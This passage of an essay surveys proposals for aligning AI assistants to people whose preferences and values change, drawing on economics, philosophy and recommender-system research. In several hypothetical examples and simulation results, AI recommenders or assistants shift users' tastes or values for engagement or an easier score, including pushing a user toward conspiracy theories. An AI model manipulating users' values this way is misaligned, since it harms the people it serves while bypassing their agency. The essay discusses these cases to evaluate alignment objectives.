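If we ignore *A* and his skill doubles, the same amount of appreciation takes him half as many hours, so he consumes more of it. Whether he also spends more hours on it depends on his elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly his consumption responds to the time required.

Heroin works in the opposite way. What the user wants is euphoria, and each dose reduces his capacity to feel it later. If that capacity halves, the price of euphoria doubles:

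| Case | Elasticity of demand | Appreciation or euphoria | Hours or doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music, after skill doubles | 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% |
| Music, after skill doubles | 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| Heroin, after capacity halves | 1.5 | Down 65% | Down 29% |
| Heroin, after capacity halves | 0.5 | Down 29% | Up 41% |

The last row describes an addict who takes more heroin and gets less euphoria from it, although his taste for euphoria has not changed. Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who foresaw all this is better off than if someone had stopped him. He would be better off still with a drug that gave him euphoria with less damage to his later capacity for it, and they suggest methadone as a possible example. An AI system that served his stable taste would look for such a drug, whereas one that served his revealed preference would order more heroin.

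They explain habits by the cost of making decisions. Suppose a woman keeps buying from one shop because looking for a better price costs her *C* each time. The price she finds is *p*, and it creeps up relative to other shops by a fraction δ with each purchase. Her costs are lowest if she searches again after *r* purchases, where

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

If a search costs $10, the price is $5 and δ is 1%, a shopper should search once every 20 purchases. If an AI assistant cuts the cost of a search to 10 cents, she should search every second purchase. If she still keeps going to the same shop, she probably likes something about it besides the effort it saves her.

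### From colour to distinction

Stigler and Becker suggest, more tentatively, that people use fashionable goods to distinguish themselves socially, by showing that they can spot early what others will later approve of. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's *Fixed Preferences and Changing Tastes* (1990) uses this idea to model a fashion cycle. In the model, members of two social classes choose among colours, and how much a person values a colour depends on how many people in each class wear it. Colours can then go in and out of fashion even though nobody's preferences about who else wears their colour change.

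In a simplified version with two colours, each member of the upper class values a colour at the share of her own class wearing it minus the share of the lower class wearing it, and the lower class copies whatever the upper class wore last season. If the upper class wore blue last season, the lower class wears blue now. Each member of the upper class would get 1 − 1 = 0 if they all stayed in blue, but gets 1 − 0 = 1 if they all move to red. Next season the lower class wears red, and the upper class goes back to blue. An upper-class member's ranking of the two colours reverses every season, but she always calculates it in the same way.

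If an assistant treats a customer's purchases as her preferences, she seems to contradict herself when she wants blue at one time and red at another. Her purchases are consistent when the assistant treats them as attempts to gain distinction, and it no longer has to choose between her tastes. It can also advise her about goods she has never bought and suggest other ways to gain distinction. Stigler and Becker point out that people also gain it from charity and prestigious occupations.

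For Nora, the underlying value would be belonging. Her coat lasts five years and a full fashion cycle takes about four and a half, so whichever colour she buys will be the one she prefers for 45% to 55% of the coat's life. Predicting the fashion would therefore barely help her. An assistant aligned to that value might suggest that she buy a coat in each colour, or that she find belonging in another way, such as joining a choir.

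### Values loose enough to fit anything

Vera's desire for distinction can explain why she buys the latest coat, and perhaps also why she wears a ten-year-old one, which could set her apart as someone who doesn't need to try. A value that explains both choices doesn't help her assistant choose a coat.

Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They call it trivial in one sense, because it only tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as possible. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) reports that economists have responded to evidence of unstable preferences mostly by adding terms to the utility function. With enough terms, a fixed function can fit any history of choices.

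We can avoid this by deriving predictions that could fail. Stigler and Becker expect fashion mainly in goods that other people can see and that don't last long, so there should be none in car pistons. Similarly, if Vera wants distinction, she should care about the colour of her coat but not of her boiler. If she also buys this season's colour in pyjamas that nobody sees, she may simply like it.

Their treatment of advertising is a more serious problem for alignment. They argue that advertising doesn't change tastes but makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product gives them more of what they want. This account is useful for predicting sales, but a false belief that a coat impresses people gives Vera no distinction. An assistant serving that value would therefore have to measure what the coat does for her, not what she thinks it does.

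### What choices can't reveal

Suppose an assistant had a precise list of possible values and a complete record of what Nora would do in every situation. It still couldn't work out what she wants from the record alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour in every situation is her policy π, and a pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with it if

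$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any *R* whatever, some planner makes the pair compatible, namely the one that produces π regardless of what she wants. At least five kinds of explanation therefore fit Nora's behaviour equally well:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Sensibly, with some mistakes | To belong |
| The reverse of sensibly, with the same mistakes | Not to belong |
| The same way whatever she wants | Nothing |
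| The action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |
| The action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly what she does |

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying *p* to *R* in any compatible pair gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The last three explanations in the table consist of π plus a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as possible. The first two are about equally complex, because a program can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

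The sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann's argument for this is not a proof. Stating it fully would require specifying every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

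Still, people judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and people can't have learned them from observation alone. So the result is no reason to give up on inferring values, but developers must choose such assumptions, for example that people who regret a purchase have usually made a mistake. Asking Nora what she values doesn't avoid the choice, because her answer is also behaviour that someone has to interpret.

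Looking at how a person reaches a decision may help reveal their motives. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand deciding whether to call or fold. She might call because she wants to win money and judges from her cards that she will. Or she might want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and call because his confident manner suggests that he has an even better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same move, but they differ in whether she pays attention to her cards or to her opponent.

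### When copying is all that lasts

The argument for serving Nora's underlying value also assumes that she has one. In the model of Acerbi and colleagues, she may like blue coats because she copied a friend's taste, and stop liking them when she copies someone else. The people she copies also change, because she copies those whose traits she currently likes. Only the rule that governs her copying stays constant. An assistant could use that rule to predict her next taste, but the rule isn't something she wants, so the assistant couldn't serve it as it could serve a wish to belong.

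Replying that she copies people to be like those she admires would add a motive that the model doesn't require, though many people may have that motive.

Di Giovinazzo and Naimzada argue that the models of Stigler and Becker and of Karni and Schmeidler lose what was original in Simmel's account of fashion by keeping preferences fixed. Individual tastes, they say, change partly in line with what the group chose before. In their own model, people have "snob" preferences, which make a good less attractive as others adopt it, and "bandwagon" preferences, which make it more attractive. Both depend on what people and their neighbours have already consumed. If that is right, the wishes to differ and to belong may grow and fade, and an assistant that treated Nora's wish to belong as permanent could be as out of date as one that still bought her blue coats. The model can only show that this is possible,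 so researchers have to follow people over time to find out how much these wishes change.

### Distinction for everyone

Even if Vera's wish for distinction is real and lasting, assistants may be unable to satisfy it for everybody. Stigler and Becker write that distinction is scarce and that people largely take it from one another. Suppose ten people each have an assistant that can spend $100 of its owner's money to raise her standing by 9 points, which lowers each of the others by 1 point. If only Vera's assistant does this, she gains 9 points. If all ten do it, each person gains 9 points, loses 9 and is $100 poorer. Yet no assistant can do better for its owner by holding back, because she would still lose 9 points to the others and gain none. A ban on fashion could help consumers in this kind of situation.

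In Matsuyama's model, helping everyone belong can be just as futile, even though belonging looks easier to share. Suppose assistants make it so easy to change coats that people reconsider their colour every five months instead of every five years. The cycle then shortens from four and a half years to four and a half months. Nora changes coats twelve times as often but spends the same share of her time in the colour she prefers, because everyone's opportunities to switch have sped up equally. She would gain if she alone had an assistant.

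Distinction may be less scarce if people seek it in different pursuits. Ten people could each be the best at a different thing, such as chess or gardening, and be content with that. An assistant that helped Vera find such a pursuit would do less harm to her neighbours than one that kept her ahead of them in coats. But this works only if she doesn't mind which kind of distinction she gets, and her purchases don't show whether she minds.

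### How stable broad values are

The best-known research on broad values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and others, who call them basic values. As Kanwal and Tran summarize it, people across cultures organize their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, even though their everyday preferences vary widely.

Even when people share a set of dimensions, each person's priorities can change over time. According to Kanwal and Tran, adolescents are especially sensitive to their peers, which makes novelty and social approval more important to them. Older adults increasingly prioritize emotional stability and meaningful relationships. This matters particularly for fashion, because the wish for approval is one of the values most likely to underlie it. Nora may want to belong at both 16 and 60, but she might give up far more for it at 16.

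Values also differ between generations. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their core values under the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. If 30% of an older generation and 60% of a younger one put self-expression above security, the national share rises from 40% to 50% as the younger generation grows from a third of adults to two thirds. If a developer surveyed the country once and fixed the result as an AI's target, the target would grow out of date as the generations changed.

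To measure stability within lives, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. They usually summarize the results as a correlation, which is easy to misread. Suppose adults' ratings of how much they value achievement have a correlation of 0.7 with their ratings ten years later. If the scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two randomly chosen people scored higher the first time would also score higher the second time in about 75% of cases. Some of the reversals would be noise. If surveys only a week apart correlate at 0.8, the stability of the value itself is closer to 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. But even with a perfect correlation, everyone could have come to care less about achievement, because a change that everyone shares doesn't affect the correlation.

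Broad values probably last longer than tastes in coats, partly because they are so broad. A person can value security all her life while changing her job, her politics and her diet. The breadth of these values also means that Alice's assistant can't decide whether to order the burger just from knowing that she values security and benevolence. Narrower values would give the assistant more guidance, but they would also be more likely to change.

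### Asking people what they value

Moral graph elicitation is an attempt to find values specific enough to guide an AI system. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, describes the method and a trial of it. The paper defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want a place that is open and where they can talk intimately. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship.

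To find these criteria, a chatbot built on GPT-4 asks people what they pay attention to when they make such choices. Answers like these would distinguish the two poker players. The chatbot then writes a card listing what the person attends to. Two people who value honesty may get quite different cards, because one attends to the limits of the evidence for what she is saying and the other to whether her words feel true to herself.

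In the trial, 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and politics considered how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot that interviewed them helped 97% of them produce a values card, including some who began with slogans. GPT-4 also wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

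To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Each judgment that one value is wiser than another counts as a link to the wiser value, and a link counts for more if it comes from a value with more weight. Suppose people judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A. With the usual settings, D gets 47% of the total weight, A gets 34% and B gets 18%, even if far more people voted on A than on D. So a value that few people know about can rise to the top. In the abortion case, a value contributed by a woman who had considered an abortion herself rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

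The ranking makes sense only if wisdom is transitive. If people also judged B wiser than D, the arrows would form a loop and all three values would get equal weight. The graph had only one small cycle, and the researchers report that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step, though they want more evidence. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share considered the final graph fair even if their own value had not won.

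These are good results for a process with a median length of 15 minutes, but a language model conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and wrote stories designed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. A useful check would be to write equally persuasive stories for moving from value A to value B and from B to A. If most people approve of both moves, they are judging the stories rather than the values.

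The trial also can't show that the values last, since each participant took part only once. The researchers think people's values change productively as they learn, and they intend the arrows to record such improvements. A system aligned to a moral graph would therefore serve the values that participants judged wisest, which may not be the ones a particular user has held all her life.

### Thick models of value

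*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work by proposing to align institutions such as companies and markets together with AI systems, because a user's wish for connection can become a platform's count of daily users and then a revenue target for its owners. The paper argues that neither preference rankings nor loosely worded principles can preserve the original value. A ranking treats a passing fad or an addiction the same as a lasting commitment, and a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't specify whether a system should do a student's exam for her.

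Edelman and colleagues instead propose thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. A model might accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, or require that a value arise from dealing with real moral situations. It might test whether a value stays useful from many points of view, or whether a new value corrects an omission in an old one or explains how to balance two that conflict. When a user asks for help with healthy living, an assistant built on such a model might find out that she wants energy and enjoyment, not just better test results.

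This would help with Nora, whose liking for blue would fail most of these tests while her wish to belong might pass. Vera's desire for distinction is a harder case. Many people would say that distinction is only a means to something else, such as love or self-respect, and an interviewer could keep asking until she named one of those. Her answer might be what she really wanted, or the interviewer might have talked her into something more respectable. Marshall considered the desire for distinction the most powerful human passion, so a method that tended to remove it would misrepresent a lot of people.

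Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their main example in use is the moral graph trial, so that trial's limits apply here too.

### Whether an AI system could change values

A system that can change tastes can probably change values as well, given enough time. Vera's assistant might learn that it is hard to provide distinction and that Vera is easier to satisfy once she cares more about belonging. Edelman and colleagues also worry that assistants lead people from rich values to thin aims that are easy to optimize. They want systems to distinguish such drift from changes that people would endorse on reflection. But they list as an open question how to tell whether an assistant is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating her.

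Behaviour alone can't show whether a person's values have changed, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued. Suppose that after a year with an assistant, Nora begins to buy things that set her apart. She may have come to value distinction, or she may still value belonging but the assistant has overridden her ability to act on it. Her purchases would be the same in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where she does badly by her own reward function, which is a clear test only if we already know that function.

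Uncertainty on this point can even give a system a reason to interfere. Suppose it could turn Nora into a determined seeker of distinction, and it is 99% sure that this would merely override her wish to belong. It gives a 1% chance to the idea that distinction would then be what she really valued. Leaving her alone is worth 10 points. If it interferes, she gets 8 points by her wish to belong, or 1,000 points if distinction has become her real value, because she would be so easy to satisfy. The expected total is

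$$0.99 \times 8 + 0.01 \times 1000 = 17.92$$

so the system interferes, although it is almost certain that doing so makes her worse off.

Researchers could test whether the assistant changes people's values by giving it to some randomly chosen participants and interviewing everyone before and after. They would need the comparison group because values also change without AI. If 10% of people would change their most important value in a year anyway, and the assistant raised this to 13%, a study would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The interviewers shouldn't rely on the same AI model as the assistant, since users may have picked up its way of talking about values. They should also ask about parts of life in which the assistant played no role. If Nora's choice of coats reflects a real desire for distinction, she will probably want it in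 her choir too.

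## Weighing preferences across time and judging how they changed

None of the three candidate targets gives a single answer when a person's preferences change. A developer could combine what the person wants at different times into one score, or could look at how the preferences changed and give less authority to those that came about in the wrong way.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case that tests both responses. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years, and he means to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asked for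 her promise as gone. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

His wife is in much the same position as Alice's assistant, except that Alice's craving might be over by morning, while the nobleman's new outlook could last the rest of his life. She could combine his preferences, but then she has to decide how much the wishes of his younger and older selves each count. Or she could judge the change itself by asking whether he has learned something since he was young or has just got used to the idea of being rich.

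### Adding up a person's selves

Pettigrew came to this problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. He had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with friends, and he knew the same could happen to him. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) argues that in such cases he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, not as one unified person.

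Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out the rule that follows from this. Let $u_i(o)$ be how much self *i* values an outcome *o*, and let $w_i$ be that self's weight. The value of the outcome to the whole collective is

$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The person then chooses the action with the highest expected *U*, using only her current beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Her past and future beliefs get no separate weight, because Pettigrew thinks sound current beliefs already take them into account.

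Suppose the nobleman is 50 and uses the rule to decide about his land, with these invented ratings:

| Self | Give the land away | Keep it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Aged 50 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Aged 75 | 50 | 60 | 0.2 |

Giving the land away scores 30 + 10 + 10 = 50, and keeping it scores 0 + 40 + 12 = 52, so he should keep it. If he moves a tenth of the total weight from his present self to his younger one, the scores become 58 and 44, and he should give it away.

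Pettigrew holds that rationality requires little of the weights we give to different selves beyond their summing to one, though some weightings are more reasonable than others. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share more memories and values with the present one. He would also give weight to a past self if the person is now justly benefiting from that self's sacrifices.

Burri doubts that this helps much in making decisions. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but expects that once he retires he'll want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Weighting by closeness favours his present self, so he should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to favour charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks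 it reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later, morally better values. The weighted sum can include a rule that does this, but then the decision depends mostly on a moral view.

Weighting by closeness causes a further problem for anyone who has to serve a person at more than one time. The nobleman gives most weight to his current self at both 25 and 50, so he can follow Pettigrew's advice at each age and still leave his wife with opposite instructions.

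The sum also makes sense only if every self uses the same scale. If the young nobleman had written 200 where he wrote 100, giving the land away would score 80 with the original weights and win easily, although his ranking would be the same. One remedy is to score every self's worst option 0 and best option 1. Keeping the land then wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But this treats the 75-year-old, who hardly minds either way, as caring as much as the young man who built his life around the question. It might be better to measure everything against something that matters equally to all the selves, such as avoiding a day of toothache. That could work for a man at 30 and 31, but it is less convincing for a man before and after a religious conversion, since he may have changed his mind about pain too.

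### When the choice decides who will exist

The nobleman will turn 75 whatever he does about his land. Other decisions determine which future self there will be. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. She values independence enough to find police work frustrating, but she expects the police force to make her more conformist, and a conformist Aneri would enjoy the job. Suppose that at present she rates conservation at 7 and police work at 4. If she goes into conservation, her values stay as they are and she keeps rating it at 7. If she joins the police, her later self rates that work at 8. With weight *w* on her present self, joining the police is better when

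$$4w + 8(1-w) > 7$$

which means any *w* below a quarter. So if she cares mostly about her future selves, she should take a job that she now expects to dislike, because it will turn her into someone who likes it.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, discusses a harder case. A man knows that if he marries he'll prefer to be single, and if he stays single he'll prefer to be married, so he can't just choose what he will later prefer. In his abstract, Bykvist answers that what counts is how you feel about a life while leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. Suppose the married man would rate his marriage at 4 and the single life at 6, and the single man would rate his own life at 2 and marriage at 5. Bykvist's answer compares the 4 with the 2, so the man should marry. This comparison still needs a common scale for the married man and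 the single man, only one of whom will ever exist.

Bykvist's answer is plausible advice for someone choosing his own life, but it would be dangerous as an objective for an AI system. The system could look for the version of a person who rates his own life highest and then turn him into that version. Bob gives his days 100 points as a conspiracy theorist and 10 as ordinary Bob, so a recommender that followed Bykvist's answer would turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

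The philosopher L. A. Paul objects for a different reason: people often can't know the ratings that go into the sum. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it and it changes what she values. Having a child may be such an experience. An AI system with records of a million new parents could perhaps predict a woman's later ratings better than she can. But Paul has also argued that someone who makes such a choice based on other people's statistics is no longer choosing from her own point of view.

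### Averaging over a cycle

Cyclical preferences might seem the best case for combining what a person wants at different times, since there is no special reason to treat any one phase of a cycle as the right one. A developer could give every moment of a full cycle equal weight.

Suppose Nora's ideal width for the hem of her trousers moves smoothly between 16 and 32 centimetres and back over a period *T*:

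$$\text{ideal}(t) = 24 + 8\sin(2\pi t/T)$$

She is buying one pair of trousers to last the whole period. If her dissatisfaction with a width *x* is the square of its distance from her ideal, the average over the period is $(x-24)^2 + 32$, which is lowest at 24 centimetres, the best compromise. But her ideal is within a centimetre of 24 for only 8% of the time. For half of the time, she wants trousers at least 5.6 centimetres wider or narrower than the compromise. The widest pair would be within a centimetre of her ideal for 16% of the time, twice as often as the compromise.

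So whether the compromise is good depends on how much she minds small errors. If she minds them only slightly, she should buy the average pair. If a slightly unfashionable pair is as bad to her as a very unfashionable one, she would do better with an extreme pair that is exactly right for a while. If she has only two options, such as a blue coat and a red one, and prefers each for the same length of time and by the same amount, their weighted sums are equal.

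Nora has less need for a compromise if she can replace the trousers as her tastes change, because the system can then choose a pair for each phase. Averaging also assumes that her earlier taste will come back. If widths are falling permanently, a pair chosen to suit the past and the future equally will look old-fashioned.

### Objectives tied to doing nothing

A weighted sum takes each self's preferences as given, including those the AI system produced. Carroll and colleagues describe two objectives that try to exclude the system's influence by using the inaction baseline.

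Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had at that time under inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{q} P(q_t = q \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_q(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Unlike initial reward, this objective lets the person's standards develop, and the system can't raise its score by changing them. But the system can still do harm that only the changed person would notice. The news reader from the clickbait example rates clickbait above ordinary news until she loses trust in the feed. If the system did nothing, she would never lose that trust, so the objective keeps using her early ratings and the system shows her clickbait forever, even after she stops trusting the feed. The objective also pushes Derek into poetry, because he would still dream of being a poet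 if nobody had encouraged him.

Natural development can also be bad. Suppose again that Bob's friends give him a 2% chance each month of permanently becoming a conspiracy theorist. With his earlier ratings, showing him conspiracy theories scores better than leaving him alone once the chance that his friends would have converted him anyway exceeds 35%, which happens in month 22. From then on, the system shows him conspiracy theories even if he has resisted his friends.

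Constrained real-time reward is stricter. The system maximizes the person's ratings as she gives them, but only among policies under which her reward function develops exactly as it would have under inaction:

$$P(q_0,\dots,q_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(q_0,\dots,q_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This condition protects Bob, Derek and the news reader. It also forbids a tutor from getting a child to enjoy algebra, and the recommender from lowering Bob's chance of conversion by even one percentage point. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. A real feed could hardly meet the condition, since almost anything it shows will affect somebody.

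### A recommender penalized for changing tastes

A developer could relax the constraint by letting the system change people's preferences but penalizing it for doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach with simulated users.

Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and so was each item. Users got more value from items whose directions were close to their own, and chose them more often. Their preferences drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. Users in some parts of the circle were set to choose less randomly, which made them easier to please, so a recommender could gain by moving users' preferences there. The baseline was a feed that showed items at random.

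The experiment compared recommenders that optimized only for the next choice with ones that planned over the whole interaction. The reward for the penalized versions gave equal weight to how well the chosen items suited the user's current preferences, her original preferences, and the preferences she would have developed under the random feed. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users.

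| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender moved users into one region of the circle. They were satisfied there, but on balance they chose things they would have disliked had they used the random feed. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, according to Carroll and colleagues' own figures. They call the reduction slight, but a company would notice it.

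The penalized systems predictably did well on the two added scores, because the researchers trained them to. The researchers also trained a model to predict users' preferences from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. A penalized recommender trained on this model's predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. This result is more useful because companies can't observe users' preferences directly. However, the model overestimated the sum of the harmful recommender's three scores, putting it at 7.2 when the true sum was 3.4, although it still ranked the penalized system higher.

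Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward influencing users, and they don't claim that real users behave this way. They call the shifts they don't penalize "safe", meaning only that developers have some reason to trust them. A system that helped people break a bad habit would receive the same penalty as one that created the habit.

### No worse than doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues later proposed a rule that allows influence if every version of the person agrees to it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if, for every state of mind *q* that the system could bring about,

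$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_q(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_q(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

Doing nothing always passes this test. So the rule, called ParetoUD, also forbids the system from choosing a policy if another policy that passes is better by at least one reward function and worse by none.

The rule permits help in the case of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Suppose the possible Taylors give these ratings:

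| Taylor's state of mind | Become a cook | Become a teacher | Stay stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cook | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Teacher | 5 | 10 | 0 |

In every row, both careers rate higher than staying stuck, so the system must encourage one of them. It has no basis for choosing between them, because the cook would rather be a cook and the teacher would rather be a teacher. Carroll and colleagues let the system break the tie arbitrarily and suggest that later work could look for a fairer method. The rule does avoid one of the weighted sum's problems. It compares ratings only within each row, so multiplying all the teacher's ratings by a hundred would not change the result.

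In Bob's case the rule permits only inaction. Ordinary Bob rates each day of conspiracy theories 110 points below being left alone, while the conspiracy theorist rates it 200 points above, so one of them always objects. Diana, who is tired and on the couch, has the same ratings, so the rule never lets her personal trainer nudge her. Kanwal and Tran, in their paper on Constructive Alignment, object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. They seem right, although the rule doesn't always recommend it, as Taylor's case shows.

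If a person would object to a policy in even one state of mind they could reach, that objection can rule the policy out, however unlikely the state is. Oddly, this means a system may have to leave Taylor alone simply because it is more capable than another. If it can turn Taylor into a hermit who values being stuck, it must satisfy that version of Taylor too.

Requiring all the selves to agree can also protect a person too little. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he aims for two and drinks one. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His original self wanted to drink two, and the frightened versions of him want to drink even more, so they all prefer this to inaction and the rule allows it. Yet his rating of his own life falls from −1 to −5 because he is now anxious.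 Bykvist considers a similar case in which a man would prefer marriage whether or not he married, but would hate his married life and love his single one. Bykvist thinks he should stay single.

### What makes a change legitimate

All these rules compare preferences before and after a change without accounting for how it happened, which most people would want to know about the nobleman. Nora Ammann, who has called this the problem of legitimate value change, argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems could cause the illegitimate kind. Roughly, a change is suspect if it bypasses or weakens a person's ability to steer it. The nobleman is still in charge of his own thinking if he learns more about farming and concludes that the peasants would be worse off, but not if an adviser keeps unwelcome facts from him.

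In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a kind of change in values that people direct themselves. An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she so far grasps only dimly. For example, a student might take a course in classical music because she suspects there is something in it worth loving, though she finds it dull now. She can't fully justify the effort by what she currently values. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, seems to be an aspirant too. He values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity slightly more, and he expects that he will if he spends time with his friend Gail.

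Aspiration gives an AI system a fairly clear role, which is to help with a change that a person is already attempting and to stop when she asks. But advertisers are skilled at giving people aspirations, so the system would need to know where the aspiration came from. Many good changes also begin without an aspiration, as people's fondness for their in-laws usually does.

Asking a person afterwards whether she approves of a change in her values may not settle whether it was legitimate, because she may approve only as a result of the change. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without taking any options away and can lead to experiences that change their values. Pettigrew discusses a test that makes a nudge legitimate if the people nudged would judge it so themselves. Alice's assistant would pass this test. Pettigrew looks for an alternative in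 his weighted sum, which counts the earlier self as well, but this brings back the problem of setting the weights.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran propose combining several tests. Under Constructive Alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but may use only policies that keep her preferences on an acceptable path. They suggest five conditions:

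- Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values should not be in too much conflict with each other over time.
- At the end of the period, she should not wish that things had gone differently by more than a set amount.
- Her preferences should not move too far from how they would have developed under a baseline policy.
- The system should not be expected to increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.
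- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The model separates a user's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from the interface's design, so one can ask whether a change came from the algorithm or from how a company laid out its app. It leaves the thresholds, measures and baseline for others to choose.

The conditions work only in combination. When Alice's assistant soothes her into eating burgers routinely, it satisfies two of them very well. Her cravings no longer conflict with her goals, because she has dropped the goals, and she ends up with no regrets. The assistant violates the fourth condition if it misled her about her health. If everything it told her was true, only the limit on influence and the duty to keep her options open could rule out what it did.

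The limit on influence compares two averages. At each time *t*, it measures the distance *d* between the preferences expected under the system's policy π and under the baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[q_t]\big)$$

Here *q* covers only her preferences. Each Δ(*t*) must stay below one limit, and their sum below another. Because the formula averages first, it can miss large effects. If a feed is equally likely to move a man 20 points left or 20 points right, his expected position is unchanged and Δ is zero. The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use would count this effect, because it compares the whole range of possible outcomes.

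### Teaching, therapy, advertising and fashion

Whether an AI tutor exceeds a limit on Δ can depend on the baseline. Suppose a girl's liking for algebra is 30 out of 100 and would stay there without lessons. A human tutor would raise it to 50 in a year, and an AI tutor would raise it to 70. If the limit is 25, the AI tutor exceeds it when the baseline is no tutor (a gap of 40) but not when the baseline is a human tutor (a gap of 20), which is the comparison Kanwal and Tran suggest for education. However, an AI tutor so dull that her liking stayed at 30 would also be 20 points from the human tutor baseline. Δ is the same for both AI tutors, so telling them apart requires someone to judge that liking algebra is good.

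Therapy fits Callard's account best because the person has usually asked to change. For the same reason, it is the worst fit for any rule that protects a person's existing course. Without intervention, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, might continue in them for years, and the constrained objective forbids a chatbot to interfere. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's present path includes harm such as addiction, and that protecting his agency may then require intervening. A chatbot could agree on aims with Charlie at the start, review them with him every few weeks, and make it easy for him to leave. This would not guarantee that the change is good, but it would give him regular chances to reject it while he still remembers why he came.

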